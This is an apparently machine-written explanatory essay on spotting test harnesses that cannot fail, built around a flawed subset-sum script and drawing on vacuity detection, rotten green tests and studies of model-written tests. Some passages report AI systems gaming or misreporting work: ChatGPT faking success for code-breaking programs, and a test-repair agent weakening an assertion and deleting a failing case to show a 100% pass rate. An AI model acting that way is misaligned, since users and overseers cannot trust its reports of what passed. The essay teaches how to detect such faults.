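# Reading a user's test harness for checks that cannot fail before running it

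## What is a test harness, and how can it pass without checking anything?

A test harness is code that runs a program on inputs and reports whether the program passed. People who bring a new algorithm, proof or discovery to a language model often attach a script that "verifies" the result, and its last line of output tends to be some version of "all tests passed". That line is useful evidence only if the script would have printed something else for a program that was wrong. A language model can often find that out by reading the script before anyone runs it.

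### The parts of a harness

Suppose a user has written a Python function, `solve(nums, target)`, and claims that it solves the subset-sum problem quickly. The problem is to decide whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. For the list 3, 9, 14 and the target 17, the function should return `True`, because 3 + 14 = 17. For the same list and the target 10, it should return `False`, because none of the eight possible selections (counting the empty one) adds up to 10.

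Here `solve` is the implementation under test, the user's code whose correctness is in question. The inputs are the lists and targets that the harness passes to it. To judge an output, the harness also needs an oracle, which supplies the right answer for comparison. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work and uses it slightly more broadly, for any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. For subset sum, a slow oracle that tries every selection takes a few lines of code. A laptop can quickly try all 4,096 selections from twelve numbers, but sixty numbers allow more than a quintillion, so this oracle only works on short lists.

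The comparison itself is usually written as an assertion, a statement that raises an error when a condition is false. In Python, `assert actual == expected, "wrong answer"` raises an `AssertionError` with the message "wrong answer" if the condition is false, according to the blog post *Unravelling assertions*. Python calls this kind of error an exception, and it interrupts the normal run of the code. Surrounding code may catch the exception and carry on; if none does, the program stops and Python prints the error.

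When a program stops, it also returns a number, called the exit code, to whatever launched it. Zero means success and anything else means failure, a convention documented in GNU's *Exit status*. A Python program that stops on an uncaught exception gets exit code 1 automatically, as mathspp's *Setting the exit code* shows with a script that divides by zero. No such convention applies to a success message like PASSED, which is ordinary text that any program can print at any time.

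In a sound harness, an incorrect `solve` gives a wrong answer, the comparison with the oracle is false, the assertion raises an exception, nothing catches it, and the program exits with code 1 before it prints the success message. A fault at any of these steps can let the incorrect `solve` pass.

### A harness with five defects

The user's claim is very large, because a correct polynomial-time `solve` would prove that P = NP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers come with a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For subset sum, the certificate is the selection itself, which anyone can add up. Subset sum is NP-complete, which means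 that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, which discusses AI results from October and November 2026, notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists whether P = NP as unsolved.

Expert opinion is strongly against the user. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow such algorithms must be, then raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Results like these are arriving within weeks of each other, so a model should be wary of dismissing a claim only because the problem is old and famous, when it can at least inspect the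 script.

Here is the script. The letters on the right mark the defects.

```python
import random
from itertools import combinations
from unittest.mock import patch
from solver import solve               # implementation under test

def brute_force(nums, target):         # oracle: tries every selection
    return any(sum(c) == target
               for r in range(len(nums) + 1)
               for c in combinations(nums, r))

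def run_tests():
    random.seed(42)                                          # D
    for _ in range(1000):
        nums = [random.randint(1, 10**6) for _ in range(12)]
        target = sum(random.sample(nums, 6))                 # D
        try:                                                 # C
            expected = brute_force(nums, target)
            actual = solve(nums, target)
            assert (actual == expected, "wrong answer")      # A
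        except Exception:                                    # C
            pass
    print("1000/1000 PASSED")                                # E

with patch("__main__.brute_force", solve):                   # B
    run_tests()
```

At a glance it looks respectable. It has an independent oracle, a thousand random cases, an assertion with a helpful message and a tally at the end. What is wrong with it:

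- (A) The assertion tests a two-item tuple, made of the comparison and the message, instead of the comparison.
- (B) The script patches the brute-force oracle to call `solve`, so it compares `solve` with itself.
- (C) The loop body sits in a `try` block whose `except Exception` catches every ordinary error and does nothing with it.
- (D) The seed (the starting value that fixes a pseudo-random sequence) never changes, and every target is the sum of six numbers from the list, so the right answer is always `True`.
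- (E) The script prints "1000/1000 PASSED" whatever happened in the loop.

The harness cannot report a wrong answer. It still prints "1000/1000 PASSED" and exits with code 0 if `solve` always returns `False`, returns the word "banana", or divides by zero on its first line. The script can still break in other ways. A syntax error in `solver.py` makes the import on the fourth line fail, and if `solve` never returns, the harness never finishes.

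The five defects vary in severity. Either A or B alone would let through every wrong answer that `solve` gives consistently. C and E hide failures only in combination, because without C an uncaught exception would end the program before the final line, and without E an accurate count would expose the cases that C hides. D is the narrowest defect, since with the other four fixed the harness would reject many wrong functions, but a function that returns `True` for everything would still score 1,000 out of 1,000.

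A user can write any of these checks in good faith. A is a long-standing mistake in Python. *PEP 679* (Galindo Salgado and Ulbrych, 2022), which proposed making the line behave as its writer intended, calls the mistake common, partly because beginners take `assert` for a function. The Python Steering Council rejected the proposal in October 2025, reasoning that the warning in recent versions of Python is probably enough. A user who runs the example should therefore see a `SyntaxWarning` above the success message. Python prints no warning about the other four checks.

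### The vacuous pass

A vacuous pass is a report of success along a path (a sequence of executed lines) on which nothing examined the claimed property. Hill (2026) uses the term as a working label in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, applying it to a program for checking evidence files. A comparison counts as an examination only if its outcome can change the verdict. In Defect A, Python computes `actual == expected` a thousand times, but the result has no effect.

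The simplest case is a harness that runs no tests. For years Python's standard test runner, `unittest`, exited with code 0 when it found nothing to run, so an automated build got the same exit code from a misplaced test folder as from one whose tests all passed. A Debian Linux developer asked for a change in the forum thread *Unittest: Fail if zero tests were discovered*, pointing out that a package could go from running its whole suite to running none of it without anyone noticing. Another test runner, pytest, already returned a special exit code, 5, in that case, and Python 3.12 adopted the same code.

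The change exposed many empty passes. Kulkarni, in *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure*, reported that one test of an Ubuntu package had run zero tests for at least three releases and counted as a success each time. When Kulkarni ran the package's tests by hand, many of them seemed to fail. The released fix commented out the empty test. Stefano Rivera built 6,440 Debian packages after the change. Of these, 1,483 failed to build, and 1,124 of the failures had "NO TESTS RAN" in their logs, which is more than one in six of all the packages built. That number somewhat overstates the problem. Julian (2024), in *Bug#1024971*, guessed that most of the 1,124 packages have no tests at all. Still, the old exit code didn't distinguish those packages from the misconfigured ones.

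### Where the idea comes from

Hardware engineers ran into the same problem with model checking in the 1990s. A model checker takes a description of a design, with all the states the design can be in and the moves between them, and a formula stating a property the design should have. It then checks whether the property holds on every possible run. If the property fails, the engineer gets a counterexample, but if it holds, the checker traditionally reports only that it does.

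The property "every request is eventually acknowledged", for example, means that at every moment, if there is a request, an acknowledgement follows later. This is an implication, and an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if the engineer has set up the environment so that no request ever arrives, the property holds even for a chip with no acknowledgement circuit.

Beer and colleagues, working on hardware verification at IBM, described how to detect such cases automatically in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). ACTL is a restricted language for writing these properties. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, call this the seminal paper and describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. In the request example, we can strengthen the property to "every request is eventually followed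 by something impossible" and run the checker again. The new property fails in a design where requests arrive. It still holds in the design without requests, which shows that the original property passed there regardless of the acknowledgement.

Trivially valid formulas drew attention because they were so common. Beer and colleagues reported that typically about 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a design, and that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The "always" looks too strong. *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, a later paper by Ben-David and Kupferman that shares an author with the original, acknowledges that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless. The 20% figure would be a guess if applied to the scripts that users show to a language model,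 but it suggests that vacuous success is a routine hazard even for specialists in writing specifications.

The parallel with a test harness is close for one of the five defects and looser for the rest. Part of the user's claim is the implication that if no selection reaches the target, `solve` returns `False`. Under defect D, no such target ever comes up, just as no request ever reaches the chip, so that part of the claim holds over all thousand cases because none of them can contradict it. Defects A, B and C are in the checking code. A model checker's vacuous yes is a correct answer to an uninformative question, whereas the example harness discards the comparison or compares two copies of the same answer.

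### Passing, being able to fail, and being right

When a user pastes in a line of output, it is easy to confuse three statements: the harness passed, the harness could have failed, and the claim is true.

A user who says the harness passed is probably reporting one run accurately, but a model can read the script to investigate whether it could have failed. Barr and colleagues use "oracle" for the whole procedure that judges a program's behaviour. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The example harness accepts any answers `solve` gives, as long as `solve` loads and returns, so it is complete but unsound. In the terms of *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, it never raises a false alarm and it misses every fault.

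The effect on the third statement follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a claim is true, after a pass, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

For the example harness, both probabilities are essentially 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Anyone who shares Aaronson's view gives P = NP a chance of about 4%, and the chance that this particular `solve` proves it must be smaller still. Even a thousand reported passes neither raise nor lower that chance, because the harness would report them whether or not `solve` is correct.

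With all five defects repaired, a pass would be evidence of whether `solve` gives right answers on short lists. It still wouldn't test the claim about running time, because no line of the script measures time. For subset sum, a well-known textbook method always gives the right answer by building a table of all the sums it can reach, up to the target. The work grows roughly with the length of the list times the size of the target. This is quick for the six-digit numbers in the example, but with twelve-digit numbers the input is about twice as long and the table about a million times larger, so the method is not polynomial in the length of the input. A user who had rediscovered it could answer every test in the repaired harness correctly and still be wrong about having a polynomial-time algorithm. Timing the runs would help catch that case, but establishing a bound on the running time for all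 inputs requires a proof.

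## Why read the harness before running it, and in what order?

A harness like the subset-sum example can arise by accident. The user may not have written it, since people who work out an idea with a chatbot often get the code that tests it from the same chatbot.

### Where empty harnesses come from

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, came to believe in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times obtained his entire chat history and told the story that August (text in DT Next, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*). Brooks had not finished high school and had no training in computer science. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), ChatGPT first suggested applying the theory to the knapsack problem, the problem of finding the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Subset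 sum is a special case of it. ChatGPT then talked Brooks through running Python code in Google Colab, an online programming service, though he had no idea what the code was doing.

The conversation moved on to encryption. By the Times's account, ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break it, then faked success when they made little headway. Brooks couldn't tell the difference. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and at least one answer cited the code as proof. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces a message of 13 May in which ChatGPT told him that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys" and that he wouldn't be debugging syntax if this were only a story. But a script can need real debugging and still check nothing, and someone who can't read it has no easy way to see this. Brooks went on to warn the US National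 Security Agency and the Canadian police.

Terence Tao, a mathematician consulted by the Times, was not persuaded by the formulas or by the programs meant to prove them. He said that when a language model is asked for code to verify something, "often it will take the path of least resistance and ..."

Tao was giving his expert impression of mid-2025 models. The measurements published since then are mixed. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files made by five coding agents (models that edit and run code on their own) from December 2024 to July 2025, and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or none. I would not read that as four in five tests being empty, because a change to an existing file can leave older assertions in place, and the "weak" class includes plain true-or-false assertions, which can fail. Among newly created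 files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports contrary evidence from 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) in 391 Java repositories. When agents had helped, the odds that newly added tests contained an oracle were about 1.7 times as high as in purely human work. But somebody had often reviewed these changes before they were merged, whereas nobody has reviewed a script that a user generated alone in a chat.

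A sound test can also lose its check later. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a system of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a business application. One test required a value to equal exactly 5. On the fourth round of repairs, the agent replaced this with a check that the value was "truthy", which 6 or 600 would also pass. In another set of tests, it deleted a case that it had repeatedly failed to fix, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate for the rest. Lee attributes this to the agent's only feedback, which was whether the tests passed when it ran them again. The examples come from a single prototype, so they are weak evidence of how common this is. But a user who pastes an error into a chatbot and asks for a version that works gives it much the same feedback, and wrapping the loop in `try` and `except`, as in Defect C, is a quick way to satisfy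 the request.

Human programmers also write tests that cannot fail. In *Rotten Green Tests* (2018), Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues looked for tests that pass and contain assertions but never execute them. In the Pharo programming system, they found tests whose author had misunderstood how Pharo writes text to a stream, so the tests looped over an empty result with their only assertion inside the loop. Someone reported one of these tests in February 2013, but the project closed the report without acting on it, and the test was still there at the end of 2017. Ten tests of Pharo's compiler had a reversed condition, which skipped the test when the source code was available instead of when it was unavailable, as the comment specified.

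The follow-up by Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019), also called *Rotten Green Tests*, found 294 such tests among 19,905, or about 1.5%. The share is small, but many projects can have at least one such test. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) found them in 26 of 67 popular Java projects.

A check that works in one test may never run when it is reused in another. Martinez and colleagues describe several tests in Apache Flink, a data-processing system, that shared one routine. The routine returned early if the component under test lacked a certain feature. In the runs they recorded, the component always lacked it, so the later assertions never ran. A user who adapts a test template from a different problem can inherit a similar early exit.

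Some harnesses give misleading results. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) presents a case in which a test file originally required two different answers, 784 and 576, for the same input. The right answer is 784, and only a curriculum board may change the file. An earlier edit loosened the check for 576 to accept either number, so the tests now pass. The model that took over the job read the test file, the code and the worked answers, then ran the tests and submitted its work. To succeed, it had to undo the earlier edit or report it, and the commit log contained the evidence of that edit.

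The model can rarely tell from the script alone whether its author meant to deceive anyone. It doesn't need to know that to judge the result, because a pass from checks that cannot fail is not evidence, whatever the author intended.

### Why the order matters

A pass that was certain in advance is just as uninformative if the model only learns this after the run, so in principle a careful model could run the script first and inspect it later. But it still has to inspect the script, even if the script tries an enormous number of cases.

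To see why, suppose the model is unsure whether the harness can fail. Let *v* be the probability that it passes everything, and *f* the probability that a working harness would pass an incorrect implementation. If correct implementations always pass, and true and false claims are equally likely to come with an empty harness, the ratio from Bayes' rule becomes:

P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false) = 1 / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

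A pass can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 1/*v*, where *v* is the model's estimated probability that the harness is empty. If *v* is 50%, a pass can at most double the odds, whether the script ran a thousand cases or a billion. Adding cases reduces only *f*. Someone has to examine the harness to reduce *v*, and getting it down to 1% raises the limit from 2 to 100.

One practical reason to read the harness first is anchoring, the influence of early information on later judgement. The Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from Brooks's conversation and asked for the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, whatever point in the conversation they started from. But when Brooks described his discovery to Gemini in a fresh conversation, it put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Milton notes, however, that Brooks had consulted Gemini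 once before, with more leading questions, and it had replied that such a theory would make him a modern Einstein.

This evidence is weak, since it comes from one man's chats and from models that are now well out of date, and it doesn't isolate the effect of a printed PASS. But "1000/1000 PASSED" at the top of a conversation is similar context, and it would add to whatever biases models already have when they review code. The message can also mislead the user. Once a model has run the script and repeated its last line, the user has heard the success message from two sources, and a later explanation that it meant nothing will sound like backtracking.

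Reading the harness first is also safer, because running it runs everything in it with the permissions of whoever launched it. In Python, importing a file executes its top-level code, so the line `from solver import solve` runs any code outside the functions in `solver.py` before the first test starts. If one of those lines deletes a folder or uploads saved passwords, that happens even if the harness never calls `solve`.

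Asking pytest only to list the tests still runs code, because pytest has to import the test files and any `conftest.py` (a file of shared set-up code). Importing the example harness would start the whole test run, because its last two lines do so unconditionally.

The model should therefore also read the user's other files, at least those the harness imports. Even a careful reader can miss a harmful line in a long or deliberately obscure file, so it is sensible to run the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, no passwords and no files that anyone needs. A model that can't run code itself should consider the risk before replying "run this and tell me what it prints", since the user will probably run it on their own computer.

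### Reading backwards from the success message

The purpose of reading the harness is to find out whether a wrong answer could change the verdict, so it makes sense to start from the verdict and work back towards the inputs.

1. Find the success message or exit code that the user relies on. What would stop it from appearing?
2. Go back to the assertions, or whatever else does the checking. Can the condition be false, and would a failure get as far as the success message?
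3. Look at the two values that each assertion compares. Is one of them the output of the implementation under test, and does the other come from somewhere independent?
4. Find the code that produced those values. Which code actually runs under each name at the moment of the call?
5. Look at the inputs. Would an incorrect implementation give a wrong answer on any of them?

In the subset-sum harness, the first step leads to the unconditional `print` line, and the `except` clause just above it catches most of what could keep the program from reaching that line. A `solve` that calls `sys.exit()` would still prevent the message from printing, because the call raises `SystemExit`, which the clause doesn't catch. The program would then normally end with exit code 0 and no success message, so the model has to establish whether the user relies on the exit code or the message. But the last few lines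 of the function are enough to show that a wrong answer can't stop the message.

The remaining steps are still worth doing, because a user who hears only about the `print` line will fix only that. In the second step, the reader finds the assertion that tests a tuple. In the third, the reader finds that the script correctly compares `actual` with `expected`.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A reader who looks up `brute_force` finds a genuine oracle near the top of the file and may stop there. A patch at the very bottom, outside the function that does the testing, replaces that oracle, and a reader will notice this only by asking what the name refers to during the run. In the fifth step, the model finds that every target is a sum of numbers from the list. It therefore finds the defects in the order E, C, A, B, D.

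Someone reading from the top would reach the same lines, but only after seeing the oracle and the thousand random cases, which make the script look trustworthy. Reading backwards also saves effort in a long file, since the model can skip code that doesn't affect the verdict.

At the second step, it helps to ask what else could make the condition true. In *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which models build the software that surrounds a coding agent, the software must stop the agent from reading files outside its permitted folder. The test tries to read one through a link and asserts that the file's contents don't appear in what the software sends to the model. A program that blocks the access passes, but so does one whose file reader is broken and can't read anything. *Doc2Harness* therefore adds a positive control, a related check that the program can perform the ordinary operation, and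 records the test as failed if the control fails.

Some faults can't be found by reading the tests. In five of the compiler tests that Delplanque and colleagues examined, the source code looked fine, but Pharo rewrote it while the program was running, and a bug in the rewriting inserted a return before the assertion.

### Why not ignore the harness and write a new one?

For many claims, the model could skip this inspection and write its own test. For subset sum, for example, a brute-force oracle takes four lines, random lists are easy to generate, and one confirmed wrong answer refutes the claim regardless of what the user's script prints. Auditing someone else's code can easily take longer than writing such a test.

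I think this objection is mostly right when there is an independent oracle that is easy to use. It is stronger if the supplied script is very long or looks risky to run. According to Milton, one cryptography expert who replied to Brooks did something similar, sending him puzzles to crack with the new theory. If someone claims to factor large numbers, the whole test can be to multiply the proposed factors together.

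But a new test can also pass when the code is wrong. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asked models to write tests, then ran them against deliberately broken code. In one task, it replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, had tested the function on a mailbox with two messages, both already read. Its assertions required the function to return 0, make no calls and leave both messages in place, all of which the broken version did. The reference solution used unread messages and messages due for deletion, so a working function had to change something.

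Getting a test to run is also easier than making it useful. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with three coding agents on 165 tasks that involved writing parts of tests. The agents' tests ran more often, particularly in Java, but were no better at catching faults. Extra time helped a few more tests run but did not make them more faithful to what the original developers had checked.

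*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that some generated test files contain replacements for the code they should test. Banik and colleagues cite experiments in which models often wrote assertions that recorded what a program did, including its bugs, instead of what it should have done. A model can reduce the second risk by working out the expected answers from the problem statement before it reads `solve`.

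Reading the old harness is still useful when the model writes a new one. If the new test fails, the user has one script that prints PASSED and another that prints an error, and no particular reason to believe the second. The model can give them a reason by pointing to the line that makes the old script print PASSED whether or not the code works.

The old script also contains details that the user may never have stated as part of the claim. The example uses lists of twelve positive whole numbers, and its oracle counts the empty selection, so a target of 0 is always reachable. A new test that included negative numbers might reject a function that works as its author intended, so it would be fairer to ask the user about them first.

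Other claims have no readily available oracle. A user with a new physical simulation, for instance, may have the only reference data. The model then has to inspect the supplied harness and data, because it has nothing independent to replace them with. For subset sum, it can quickly inspect the harness and replace it. It can read the script, check the lines that define `brute_force`, and then call that function from a new file without the patch. The same five questions apply to the new file.

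## Which assertions can never fail?

An assertion catches a wrong answer only if the program reaches it and its condition is false for that answer. Some conditions are true whatever `solve` returns, either because of how the author wrote them or because both sides of the comparison come from `solve`. Other assertions never run. Many can fail, but only for errors that have little to do with the user's claim.

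### Conditions that are true by form

Defect A in the subset-sum harness is a familiar example in Python:

```python
assert (actual == expected, "wrong answer")   # always passes
assert actual == expected, "wrong answer"     # repaired
```

When Python evaluates a condition, it treats zero, `None` and empty containers as false and nearly everything else as true. `assert` is a statement, not a function, so the parentheses in the first line create a two-item tuple instead of enclosing arguments. When `solve` is wrong, the tuple is `(False, "wrong answer")`, which counts as true because it isn't empty.

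Galindo Salgado and Ulbrych note that people often make this mistake when they split a long assertion over several lines, because parentheses are the natural way to do it. They add that `unittest` methods such as `assertTrue` do need parentheses around the condition and the message. However, `assertTrue(actual, expected)` checks only that `actual` counts as true, because it treats `expected` as the failure message.

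Python's warning for defect A reads "assertion is always true, perhaps remove parentheses?" Galindo Salgado and Ulbrych date it to Python 3.10 (2021), but the blog post *Python* (2020) already shows it, above a test that asserts 123 equals 456 and passes silently. Python prints the warning while compiling a file, and it normally saves the compiled form of any file that another file imports, so a test in an imported file may produce the warning once and never again. Python gives no warning if the author first names the tuple, as in `check = (actual == expected, "wrong answer")`, and then writes `assert check`. None of this affects a model that reads the source, because the line has the same meaning in every version of Python.

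Linters, programs that search code for likely mistakes, also catch the tuple. Pylint's *assert-on-tuple / W0199* suggests `assert x,y`, which is the right repair here, but its example of correct code unpacks the tuple and asserts each item separately. Doing that to defect A would produce a working comparison followed by `assert "wrong answer"`, which always passes because a non-empty string counts as true.

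The same rule about what counts as true lies behind several other empty assertions:

```python
assert actual == expected or "wrong answer"   # same effect as "or True"
assert len(results) >= 0                      # no list has negative length
assert is_correct                             # a function, never called
assert (p(x) for x in xs)                     # all() is missing
```

In the first line, if the comparison is false, Python evaluates the string, which counts as true. Replacing `or` with a comma fixes this. The plainer `or True` is common enough that *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark on rebuilding programs, has a lint rule against it. The length check should use the number of results the author expects. In the third line, `is_correct` refers to the function itself, which counts as true, so it needs to be called on the answer. The last line creates a generator, an object that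 produces the results of `p(x)` only on request and counts as true before it has produced any. Putting `all` in front of the parentheses makes Python compute the results and test them.

These literal forms may be rare in code that language models write. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found `assert True` in only 166 of them, or 0.06%. That count excludes tuples, stray `or` clauses and uncalled functions, but it's probably worth spending more time on where the compared values come from than on hunting for `assert True`.

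### Comparing a value with itself

```python
expected = solve(nums, target)
actual = solve(nums, target)
assert actual == expected
```

If `solve` returns `False` for a target that some selection reaches, it returns `False` on both lines and the assertion passes. The fix is to get `expected` from somewhere else, such as `brute_force`. In Defect B, a patch causes the same comparison, so the source code still shows two different function names.

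A reference file, often called a golden file, can hide the problem better:

```python
path.write_text(str(solve(nums, target)))
assert str(solve(nums, target)) == path.read_text()
```

An assertion can't fail if the test saves the code's output as the expected answer and then compares the output with that file. A common variant writes the file only if it doesn't exist yet. The first run then always passes, and later runs check that the output hasn't changed since. This is a reasonable way to protect working code from accidental changes, but it can't show that the code ever worked. The model should check whether the reference file came with the script and how the user produced it.

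*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) lists "the ugly mirror", "tautological tests" and "Self-Test" among earlier terms for this fault, and cites a proposed rule that the expected value should be a constant, not something the test computes. The rule is easy to apply and would catch both snippets above, but it would also reject the brute-force oracle, which computes its answers during the test and is sound as long as nobody patches it. So the origin of the expected value matters more than whether it is a constant. A looser rule can accept checks that cannot fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* describes an existing tool, OraclePolish, that traces whether the values in an assertion come from inputs the test controls. An expected value computed by the code under test would meet that standard, because the test itself calls that code.

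A model can list the functions that each side of the comparison depends on and look for overlap. The two sides may share only some of their code. Suppose `solve` and `brute_force` both begin by calling a helper that removes duplicates from the list. For the list 5, 5 and the target 10, the right answer is `True`, but the helper reduces the list to a single 5, so both functions return `False`. The harness can still catch other errors in `solve`, but it can't catch this one until `brute_force` stops using the helper.

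A sound comparison can also become a self-comparison when someone edits a different file. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system that records the actions of AI agents in a permanent log and uses a table to determine which details of each action other parties may see. Oswal's team replaced a hand-written table with a generated one, and they tested the generator by asserting that its table matched the hand-written one, which served as an independent oracle. They then deleted the hand-written table because they no longer needed it, and the test went on comparing the generator with itself. Its 49 assertions could no longer fail, whatever the generator produced, but they stayed in the automated test suite and appeared to provide coverage.

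The team fixed the test by writing out every expected value by hand, using the reviewed implementation from before the switch. Those values stay the same if someone changes or replaces the generator. They would also preserve any mistake the reviewers missed, so they are strong evidence that the new table matches the old one but somewhat weaker evidence that either is right. A model should trace an expected value to its current source, even if it is labeled the reference in its name or a comment.

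Python normally evaluates `actual == expected` by calling a comparison method that belongs to the type of `actual`. If `solve` returned an object whose method always gives `True`, every assertion would pass, even with a correct oracle. Python's standard library includes such an object, `unittest.mock.ANY`, for tests where a particular value doesn't matter.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls a check self-attested when the thing being checked controls the value the check uses. The paper's software runs AI agents in a loop until an automatic check accepts the work. One rule required every acceptance to come with a non-empty explanation. The code tested this by calling the explanation's own `strip` method, which normally removes surrounding spaces. An empty explanation could pass if its `strip` method had been modified to return "looks-fine". A user is unlikely to do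 this by accident. Where it matters, `assert type(actual) is bool and actual == expected` prevents this for subset sum.

Some assertions that compare two outputs of `solve` can fail. Calling it twice on the same input tests whether its answers are consistent. Reversing the list shouldn't change the answer, so `assert solve(nums, target) == solve(nums[::-1], target)` exposes a real bug whenever it fails. But a function that always returns `False` passes both tests.

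### Assertions that never run

Delplanque and colleagues introduced the term "rotten green test" for tests like the ones they found in Pharo, which pass without running any of their assertions. Green is the colour that many test runners use for a pass. The assertions themselves may be perfectly good, as in these two examples:

```python
if actual is not None:
    assert actual == expected
```

```python
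if not data_file.exists():
    return
assert solve(nums, target) == expected
```

The first test passes even if `solve` always returns `None`. To fix it, either assert that `actual` is not `None` before the comparison or remove the `if`. The second test ends early if the file is missing, and the test runner counts that as a pass. If the file is essential, the test should fail without it. If the file is optional, the test should call the runner's skip function so that the report shows the test as skipped instead of passed.

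The forum post *Rotten Green Tests project* describes a two-step method for finding such tests: list every assertion in the source, then run the tests and record which assertions execute. To record them, Delplanque and colleagues replaced each assertion routine with a wrapper that logged the call and then passed it on to the original routine. Their first tool accepted a test as soon as any assertion ran, so an unrelated check at the top, such as one that the sample data isn't empty, would have hidden a rotten comparison further down. Their 2019 version examined individual call sites, the places in the code where a test makes an assertion.

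Martinez and colleagues used a broader definition for Java, in which one unexecuted assertion is enough to make a passing test rotten. The 26 projects (of 67) in which their tool, RTj, found rotten tests had 427 between them, in four categories:

| Category | What happens in the test | Tests | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | The assertion is in a branch that doesn't run | 253 | 18 |
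| Fully rotten | The assertion doesn't run for some other reason, such as an empty loop | 110 | 16 |
| Skip | The test returns before the assertion | 48 | 6 |
| Missed fail | The author wrote an assertion that is always false, in place of the framework's "fail" command | 16 | 6 |

One of the fully rotten tests comes from Sentinel, an open-source Java project from Alibaba. The test gets a list of time windows, loops over it and asserts that each window is one of the expected ones. The list is always empty, so the assertion never runs. In a context-dependent test from Apache Flink, the assertions run only if Flink has worked out the type of a function's result, which it never did in the recorded run.

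Of the 427 cases, 111 are in a single project, OptaPlanner. Some context-dependent tests are also harmless. A test in StreamEx has one set of assertions for Java 9 and another for other versions, so each run uses only one set. RTj gives such tests a special label, but the published totals don't separate them from the rest of the 253. Missed-fail cases can be harmless too, because an always-false assertion often marks a line that the program should never reach, such as one just after a call that should raise an error. If the call raises the error, the assertion doesn't run. Two of the rotten tests that Delplanque and colleagues first found in Pharo's code browser were false alarms of this type.

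*Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) later brought the method to C++ with an extension to a widely used testing framework. The extension found 183 rotten assertions in LLVM, a large compiler project, and one in the framework's own tests. One of the LLVM repairs, *Remove a zero-trip loop and the assertions within it* (probinson, 2021), deleted a loop whose body never ran.

Loops over empty lists deserve special attention, because they come in two forms and one of them looks safe:

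```python
for x in xs:
    assert p(x)
```

```python
bad = [x for x in xs if not p(x)]
assert not bad
```

The code on top checks the items one at a time. The code below it collects the items that fail and then asserts that there are none. Both pass when `xs` is empty. The second assertion is outside any loop, so it runs every time, but if `xs` is empty, `bad` is empty too and `not bad` is true. The two checks are logically equivalent, because "every item in `xs` has property `p`" means "no item in `xs` lacks property `p`". The only practical difference is that the loop stops at the first failure while the list gathers all of them. `assert all(p(x) for x in xs)` also passes on an empty list.

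Bhardwaj and colleagues searched their own test suite for this fault and found it in 14 of 2,811 tests. Three of these were security checks, including one that no tool in their system accepts a file path. When they disabled the code that registers tools, leaving none, all three checks still passed. Another of the 14 tests was hours old, and its author had spent that day fixing the same fault elsewhere in the project. Until they ran their scanner on that new test, it detected assertions inside loops but missed the version with a list of bad items. The scanner they released looks for both and comes with a deliberately empty test that it must flag.

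Fourteen in 2,811 is only half a percent, and it comes from one project whose authors were studying this problem, so it is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs in scripts written by a chatbot. It does show that people can know about the fault and still write it.

A list may be empty because the user's data file is missing and the loading function returns an empty list instead of raising an error. An earlier line can also use up the data. If `xs` is a Python generator and the script prints `list(xs)` before the loop, the loop has no items left. When the implementation supplies the list, `for a, e in zip(actuals, expecteds)` stops at the end of the shorter list, so the assertion can still reject wrong answers, but an implementation that returns no answers passes. Writing `zip(actuals, expecteds, strict=True)`, available since Python 3.10, raises an error when the lengths differ.

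A check can even filter out the items it is supposed to test. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations on a list of known law reports, then looked up each citation that matched. An invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", passed because the pattern only matched reports on the list, so the gate found no citations to look up and therefore no bad ones.

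The usual repair is to assert that the items exist before checking them:

```python
assert len(cases) == 1000
for nums, target, expected in cases:
    assert solve(nums, target) == expected
```

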